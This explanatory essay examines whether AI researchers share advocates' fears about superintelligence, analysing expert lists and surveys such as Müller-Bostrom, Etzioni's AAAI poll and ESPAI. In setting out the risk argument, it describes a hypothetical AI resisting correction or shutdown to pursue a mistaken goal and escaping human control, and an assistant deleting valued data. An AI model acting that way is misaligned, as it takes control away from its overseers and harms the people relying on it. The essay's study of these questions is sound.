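# AI researchers, AI-risk advocates and the question of who is an expert on superintelligence

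## What is the disagreement, and between whom?

People who warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently strip it of power have long met the objection that they are not AI researchers, and that AI researchers do not share their fear. For example, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) responded to alarm from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking with the views of "genuine A.I. researchers", who were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

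The objection has changed over the years. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who became interested in the subject around 2007, recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that people first told him to come back when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. Once Gates, Musk and Hawking believed in it, he wrote, people replied that no real expert did. More recently, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answered "our survey suggests not", because only about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their greatest worry. Some critics now object on nearly opposite grounds, such as the science writer Philip Ball (2026), who in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* treats the prospect of extinction as a story that the AI industry itself imposes. Since critics have cast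 the worried people as both outsiders and insiders to the industry, it is worth establishing who they are and what they believe.

### Terms and the basic argument

Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is one of those activities.

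Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Surveys don't all use this definition. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI for them as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), avoids the term. Its report on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts of "human-level AI" from different surveys may therefore refer to different kinds of machine.

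An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, such as a future where people survive but never again decide anything important. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the warning that people define "doom" differently. The figures reported for one person can also differ. The same list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, while Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes him as saying "between 10% and 50%". Many of these estimates have no time limit or stated assumptions, and they are better evidence of how worried someone is than of how large the danger is.

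The argument for the risk starts with engineers who give an AI system a goal, or train it in a way that leaves it with one. The goal is not quite what they wanted. Grace and colleagues presented their respondents with a version from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In a weak system, people notice the mistake and correct it. A system far more capable than people might pursue the mistaken goal in ways nobody foresaw, and almost any goal would give it a reason to resist correction, because it can achieve nothing if people shut it down. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of different final goals to lead to the same sub-goals. If the system could also outwit the people trying to stop it, they might permanently lose control of it.

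### Researchers and advocates overlap

An AI-risk advocate is anyone, with or without technical training, who publicly argues that advanced AI poses an existential risk. A working AI researcher is anyone who publishes AI research or builds AI systems, whatever their view of the risk. It is easy to find people who are both, only one, or neither.

| | Worried about existential risk from AI | Not worried about it |
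|---|---|---|
| **Does AI research** | Yoshua Bengio, deep-learning pioneer | Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer and head of an AI company |
| **Does not do AI research** | Scott Alexander, psychiatrist and blogger | Steven Pinker, cognitive psychologist and author |

If the old objection were right, the top left cell would be empty or nearly empty. Bengio is in that cell, which is hard to reconcile with the objection. He, LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2015 Popular Science interviewed both Bengio and LeCun as researchers who could say whether it was time to panic. According to Alexander, Bengio began campaigning about the danger in 2023, while LeCun still says there is no cause for worry. Bengio had not stopped doing research by then. Grace and colleagues thank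 him by name as a participant in their survey, and they invited only people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022.

The bottom row is just as instructive. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander has never been an AI researcher. Neither has Pinker, and if a lack of research experience counts against the blogger's alarm it counts equally against the psychologist's calm. (Whether doing AI research is the right qualification for this question at all is a separate matter.)

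The grid is crude, and neither of its dividing lines is sharp. AI safety specialists, whose main work is studying or reducing severe risks from advanced AI, can be hard to place in a row. Paul Christiano worked on technical safety at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. In September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano is a strong counterexample to the objection if counted as a researcher, but not if counted as a professional worrier. Much of the quarrel over "what AI researchers think" depends on choices like this one.

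It is also hard to divide people into worried and not worried, because worry comes in degrees and in kinds. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI has real dangers but objects to "doomerism". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy but also lists AI among the things already doing harm. It is fair to call either of them "not worried" only if the worry is extinction.

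### Four things to disagree about

Separating four questions clears up some of this confusion: whether superintelligence is possible, when it may come, how dangerous it would be, and what to do now. An answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

**Is it possible?** Few sceptics rule superintelligence out in principle. A critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, accepts that the idea is logically consistent, but argues that the case for existential risk rests on little more than that and judges the actual likelihood to be very small. Pinker makes a more fundamental objection, that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander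 (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the GPT models have plainly become more intelligent with each generation, and that the models best at translation are also the best at sonnets and political forecasting. Alexander concedes that progress will level off somewhere but sees no good argument that it must do so at or below the human level. This seems a fair answer to the claim that machine abilities do not rise together. It does not answer Pinker's point about experiments, but that point bears more on how quickly a superintelligence could gain power than on whether anyone could build one.

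**When might it come?** Much of the apparent disagreement, at least until recently, was about dates. Popular Science's writer named time as the common thread in the researchers' replies. This makes the article's evidence weaker than its headline, because saying that superintelligence is remote is not the same as saying that it is safe. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, draws the same distinction between pointing to a long-term risk and calling it imminent. Katja Grace (2017), lead author of the ESPAI reports, suspected that many AI researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about things decades away, and so assume that worried people expect dangerous AI much sooner than those people really do.

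That diagnosis fits 2026 less well, because some worried people now expect it soon. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes one school of thought that puts world-destroying AI possibly less than three years away, and another that expects a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one but doesn't expect AI to replace everything humans do. Working researchers' forecasts have not been reliable either. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved two of those, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. This miss weakens any argument that begins "researchers say this is decades off", though it doesn't show that every other forecast is too late.

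One disagreement is about how dangerous superintelligence would be if it existed. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* collects reassurances from AI researchers, including some poor ones, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over. The most common is that people can always switch the machine off. The argument from instrumental convergence is a direct reply, since a capable system with a goal would have reason to prevent this. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* makes a better sceptical case, which is that a rogue system would run into many physical limits and researchers would have several natural points at which to step in. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI systems will have aims of their own, and whether people would notice and act in time if those aims were bad. Field's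 respondents were divided. 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system.

**What should anyone do now?** People's answers to this question often don't follow from their answers to the other three. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks superintelligence is unreal but still wants outside intervention because, in Newport's view, the companies pursuing it behave recklessly. Buterin and Alexander both take the danger seriously but disagree about what employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, should do if they believe their employer is building something that could end the world. One proposal is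 that these employees should resign at once and explain their fears to the press and to governments. Alexander opposes it, preferring to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin answers that this plan amounts in practice to the same acceleration that openly nationalistic technologists want.

### Reading a survey of researchers

The four names in the grid show that every combination exists, but not how common each one is. The only evidence on that comes from surveys, which are easy to misread.

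Take nine imaginary researchers who estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 12, 30, 80

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 144 ÷ 9 = 16%. Both are correct, but neither is "what researchers think", since only two of the nine said 5% and nobody said 16%. If the most alarmed person had answered 8% instead of 80%, the mean would have fallen by half, to 8%, and the median would have stayed at 5%. These figures were invented to resemble the 2023 ESPAI, which found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A writer who reports only one of the two can make the same researchers look calm or frightened.

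The same thing happens with dates. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), the experts' median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean, and no answer could be early enough to offset them.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. It was 15% for the 2023 ESPAI (2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses) and about 10% for Field's much smaller survey.

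A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong, but it can allow non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who do not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI society, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he felt many of them took a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would one day exist. If many sceptics also declined, the results would lean towards alarm, though one refusal cannot show that they did. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague to limit this bias, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. People who chose to attend a Harvard event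 on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from ESPAI's, although the changed wording and the two years between the surveys may account for part of the difference from ESPAI's result.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than a change of opinion. To ask when HLMI would arrive, Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The date by which HLMI had even odds of arriving was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Respondents got their version at random, so a real difference of opinion between the two halves is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

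## Were the early warnings about AI made by outsiders?

The complaint that the wrong people were worried about AI became common in the press in early 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced alarm. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quoted all three. Hawking thought that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Musk compared AI research to "summoning the demon" and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which sponsors research on the risks of new technology. Gates did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Sherman contrasted this "camp" with five people who thought the fears overblown, but only three of the five worked on AI. The others were the economist David Autor, whose remarks were about jobs, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson, who discussed responsibility for what military drones do.

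Other writers made credentials the main point. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contrasted Musk and Hawking, "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies", with Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng saw no "realistic path" from current work to the machines they feared. In May the writer Ramez Naam put the objection most directly, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). As far as Naam knew, none of the three famous men was an AI researcher or had worked substantially with AI. Naam then quoted four people who were: Ng, Yann LeCun, Michael Littman of Brown University and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. (Naam was not an AI researcher either, as he said himself, though he had managed some.)

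Naam was right about the three men, but the experts he quoted mostly rejected a fear that AI-risk advocates did not hold. Littman dismissed the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", and Ng talked about sentience and consciousness. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an AI-risk group called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had addressed this misunderstanding five months earlier in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that advocates did not expect AI to wake up or turn malicious, but feared that a capable system would use all available resources to reach its goal, causing human extinction as a side effect.

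Etzioni's objection was more relevant, since he denied that greater intelligence would bring a will or goals of its own. But it doesn't address the case where people supply the goal and get it slightly wrong. In the passage Naam chose, LeCun remarked that most people who ask what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its safeguards "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". This may well have been true, but the remark doesn't answer their question.

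### Insiders behind the celebrities

An AI researcher co-wrote at least one of the celebrity warnings. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent in May 2014, Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Moss (2014) announced the article on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all advised the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The newspaper put only Hawking's name in the headline, so readers could easily mistake the warning for a physicist's private worry, even though Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had also signed it.

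Computer scientists had also considered the danger decades earlier. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie's report is only a few lines long and doesn't give the number who answered. Even so, the poll makes it hard to believe that celebrities introduced the worry to the field.

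Not every insider wanted the question left to insiders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, said, "You cannot leave this up to the AI researchers," at a debate with Russell covered in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He also called his own profession "an arrogant crew".

### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander answered Naam within the month, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that every such article quoted the same few sceptics and never mentioned other opinions, so he compiled a list of researchers on the other side. To qualify, people had to work in AI or machine learning and be very prestigious, either as full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or as well-respected scientists at large companies. They also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent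 AI". (The singularity is the supposed point at which machines start designing better machines and leave people behind.)

Alexander named ten living researchers.

| Researcher | Position or work | View that Alexander cites |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of the standard AI textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" |
| David McAllester | Professor in Chicago; influenced the chess computer Deep Blue | Machines will design better machines, an "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
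| Shane Legg | Co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | A superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power; careful preparation might avert disaster |
| Steve Omohundro | Former professor at Illinois; worked on machine vision | Advanced AI systems are likely to share certain basic drives, some of them dangerous |
| Murray Shanahan | Professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London | Superhuman AI is both an existential threat and an existential opportunity |
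| Richard Sutton | Co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, or training by reward | "If we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Professor at Lugano; neural networks | An intelligence explosion could come within decades; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Marcus Hutter | Professor at the Australian National University | A singularity may come this century, and the value of an individual life may drop |
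| Andrew Davison | Professor of robot vision at Imperial College London | Superhuman AI may be 20–30 years away; "not in the super-optimistic camp" |
| Hans Moravec | Former professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon | Machines will surpass people by 2050 and become humanity's heirs, which he welcomes |

Alexander also cited the founders of computing. Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, made the argument about machines that design better machines.

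Because the criteria say "and/or", the ten include researchers who expect superintelligence without necessarily fearing it. Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Sutton all describe a serious danger, and Schmidhuber at least respects the concern. Hutter and Davison mainly predict that something enormous is coming, and Moravec looks forward to it. So only six or seven of the ten count against the claim that AI researchers were not worried.

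### What a hand-picked list can prove

Alexander wanted to refute the claim that no real expert took the danger seriously. One who did would be enough, so six are more than he needed.

The list does not show how many experts were worried. If only 2% of a field's 5,000 researchers feared superintelligence, a diligent blogger would still have 100 people to choose from, and could produce the same list of ten as if 60% were afraid. Naam's list of four sceptics has the same weakness. The earlier Popular Science article partly avoided this problem by quoting people chosen for their work on machine learning, not for opinions they had already published. But it quoted only four people, two of whom had founded the same company.

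Comments by two people on Alexander's list are better evidence of how common their views were in the field. McAllester wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence", and Davison spoke of "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. Both evidently thought they were in a minority, at least about how far AI would advance.

Researchers' public statements may also differ from what they think privately. Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were privately coming to see the issue as serious. That is second-hand testimony from an advocate, but researchers did have reasons to sound reassuring. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades". In March 2015, Yoshua Bengio complained in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*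 of "fear-mongering" that might put off investors and students, and he feared that people who believed the warnings might attack researchers.

Such lists also go out of date quickly. Bengio would have fitted among Naam's sceptics in 2015, but he began campaigning about the danger of AI in 2023 and would now be near the top of Alexander's list.

A commenter on Alexander's essay also argued that people who believe in superintelligence may be more likely to go into AI, just as people who are optimistic about finding life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that he could accept this argument from anyone who did not also dismiss worried non-researchers as ignorant. The argument seems to explain why some researchers expect powerful AI better than it explains why they fear it.

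An economist writing on Econlib in 2017 compared the rival lists to the long lists of economists that journalists can find on both sides of the minimum wage debate. The writer thought economists were split because they don't know enough to settle the matter, and was "very worried" if the same was true of existential threats from AI. This is a fair warning to anyone who finds a divided field reassuring, although readers can't tell from a list of names on each side whether the field is evenly divided.

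### Did sceptics and believers want the same thing?

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look bitterly divided. He thought the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the AI-risk movement did too. In his account, sceptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban anything. The sceptics put more emphasis on avoiding panic and bans, and the believers on starting the work.

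He had some good evidence for this. LeCun, perhaps the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of Sherman's five reassuring voices, said there that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI. Yet he had told the American broadcaster NPR that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort.

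Ng's view is harder to reconcile with the others. Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, reports that Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. This suggests he is unlikely to want even a few bright people working on the problem.

Alexander's formula also left out the urgency of the work, on which he admitted there were "very serious differences". Some researchers were content to deal with the problem when they came to it. Others feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that any preparation has to be done beforehand. Alexander suspected that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject had not understood that possibility. If he was right, some of the agreement existed only because one side had not yet understood the other's main argument.

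Two days after Alexander's essay appeared, Krakovna (2015) summed it up for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, writing that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". The evidence did not support a claim that broad, because Alexander had quoted about a dozen living researchers and had chosen most of them for their opinions. Popular Science had made the same generalization in the opposite direction. The consensus against bans has not lasted either, since some advocates now demand a ban.

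### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Both sides also appealed to surveys. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to publicise the danger. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. This is a lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term.

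Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two linked conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. They also asked respondents to assume it would exist at some point and divide 100% between five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

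| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median year for a 90% chance | Mean probability of "on balance bad" | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
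| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

The last two columns show average probabilities, not the share of people who expected a catastrophe. The most cited authors, for example, gave an average probability of 8%.

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three", which is the figure for all 170 replies (13% plus 18%, or 31%). The most cited authors put it at 21% and the chance of a good outcome at 60%. The overall figure is higher largely because of who answered. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and about two thirds came from people who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

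The AI researcher Toby Walsh objected to this mixture in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that people who specialise in AGI might be predisposed to expect it early. Alexander cited the pooled dates in 2015 but cautioned about sampling bias. Two years later, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he praised a newer survey because it "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences".

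The AGI group were not outsiders, though. Müller and Bostrom say that the vast majority of them did technical work, so they were working AI researchers by any ordinary definition. But they were unusual in believing that the field should aim directly at general intelligence, which makes them a poor sample of AI researchers.

Walsh polled a broader group in early 2017, using the same definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among readers of the news site The Conversation, most of them presumably not AI experts. Müller and Bostrom's pooled answer of 2040 was closest to the readers' answer. But even the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date eleven years earlier than Walsh's AI authors, so the AGI group cannot explain the whole gap between the surveys.

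Sceptics may also have stayed away from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether sceptics were missing, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. Two came from the most cited group, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than those in the group who had already replied. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle the question.

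Advocates sometimes chose less alarming numbers. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser used only the results from the most cited authors and wrote that their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was "just 8%". He also warned readers not to rely too heavily on the predicted dates, because AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting. He and Bostrom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than the scientists did.

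### Etzioni's single question

Etzioni suspected that a more representative group of experts would be more cautious than Bostrom's. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American AI society, the AAAI, sent a question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Eighty (41%) replied, including, according to Walsh, Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author. This was a better sample than Müller and Bostrom's in terms of seniority.

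The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows could choose between four answers.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He combined the last two rows and concluded that more than 92% of the Fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated the phrase. A writer at the trade magazine KMWorld called the answers "a comforting result".

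### Why "more than 25 years" does not mean "no threat"

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review, mainly objecting that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and not whether it would be dangerous. His headline follows from his results only on the assumption that something more than 25 years away cannot be a threat now. Dafoe and Russell answered that the same reasoning would dismiss the catastrophic risks of climate change. Muehlhauser had given another reason to reject the assumption in 2014, when he argued that making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If so, the work should not be put off just because superintelligence is far away.

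Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's headline wrongly included him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been miscounted in the same way, because he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

The answer that most Fellows chose also covered a very wide range of dates. One Fellow who chose it wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", and a colleague who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have had to choose it too.

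The Fellows also could not express uncertainty. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers of the most cited authors were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Somebody with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, because they thought HLMI was more likely to come after 2041, when his 25 years ended, than before. They would still have seen a considerable chance of it coming sooner. Dafoe and Russell were therefore right that the two surveys are compatible. Walsh also found the results similar if one treats Etzioni's question as asking for a 90% chance of HLMI, but he thought the question was too ambiguous to support many conclusions.

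Dafoe and Russell joked that it would have been equally fair to run a headline saying 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". That headline would overstate the experts' view a little, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

Etzioni's poll is evidence against any claim made in 2016 that leading researchers thought superintelligence was close, since only six of the 80 expected it within 25 years. The answers of the 20 Fellows who said "never" also support the headline, unlike those of the 54 who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, because a machine that will never exist cannot threaten anyone.

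Dafoe and Russell's historical example is weaker than their logic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but the case is hand-picked, and a sceptic could list promised technologies that never arrived.

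### Checking Dafoe and Russell's own figure

Dafoe and Russell then wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Müller and Bostrom do not report how many people gave a probability of 15% or more. They report only mean probabilities for these outcomes, which come to 21% for the most cited authors. The mean would be 21% if all 29 respondents had said 21%, but also if 26 had said 14% and the other three had said about 82%, in which case only three would be at or above 15%.

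The claim may still be true. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous individual answers online, and Dafoe and Russell mention a detailed analysis of their own, so they may have counted from those answers. The summary on the PT-AI website, where the survey's results appeared, does not help check the claim, because its average probabilities for the five outcomes add up to 110%. If the claim is correct, it refers to at least 15 of the 100 people invited, a small basis for a statement about the leaders of the field. Dafoe was also not neutral, since he was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

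Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should judge the risk on data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that his article had offered "unique data", and attributed the remaining differences to details and "the intricacies of the arguments". He did not address the objection that his poll had never asked about a threat.

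In 2016 Etzioni told GeekWire that the existential risk from AI was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life on Earth. In a lecture the following year, he argued that intelligence is not the same as autonomy. A computer virus is autonomous but not intelligent, while AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go, could not decide to play another game. The distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only as long as people don't build systems that are both intelligent and autonomous, and companies now sell AI agents that act on their own for hours.

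In the same lecture, Etzioni imagined telling a digital assistant to reduce the load on his hard drive and finding that it had deleted a dataset that took years to assemble. Russell's worry begins with this kind of mistake. Etzioni attributed the mistake to machines' lack of common sense. He recommended giving every AI system an "impregnable" off switch and regulating AI's applications but not AI research.

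## What probability of human extinction do AI researchers give?

The most frequently quoted figure is 5%, from ESPAI, which avoided the main faults of the earlier polls. AI Impacts invited authors from leading AI conferences, rather than people who had attended particular events, and asked them how dangerous advanced AI might be as well as when it might arrive. But half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and the question covered other catastrophes besides extinction. AI Impacts did not ask for the probability of extinction alone in its 2016, 2022 or 2023 surveys.

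### How the survey works

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues began with everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. This gave them about 21,800 names. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. Under this rule, the organisers could not pick people whose opinions they liked, and a doctoral student with one paper counted as much as a famous professor.

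The team kept the invitation vague by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to one pilot group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. Payment can also reduce bias, since it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

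Nearly all respondents got a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", much as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

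All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the period:

- The general version asked about "future AI advances" as the cause, with no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year version repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years".

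As with the two ways of asking about dates, respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so any large difference between the answers is probably due to the wording. Some results rest on only 655 of the 2,778 respondents because not everyone was shown every version. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the smaller numbers are not due to people skipping the question in disgust, as some readers have supposed.

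| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got an invitation | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2022 authors at six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | About 17% | 15% |
| Median, "extremely bad" outcome if HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median, general version | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median, loss-of-control version | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
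| Median, hundred-year version | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

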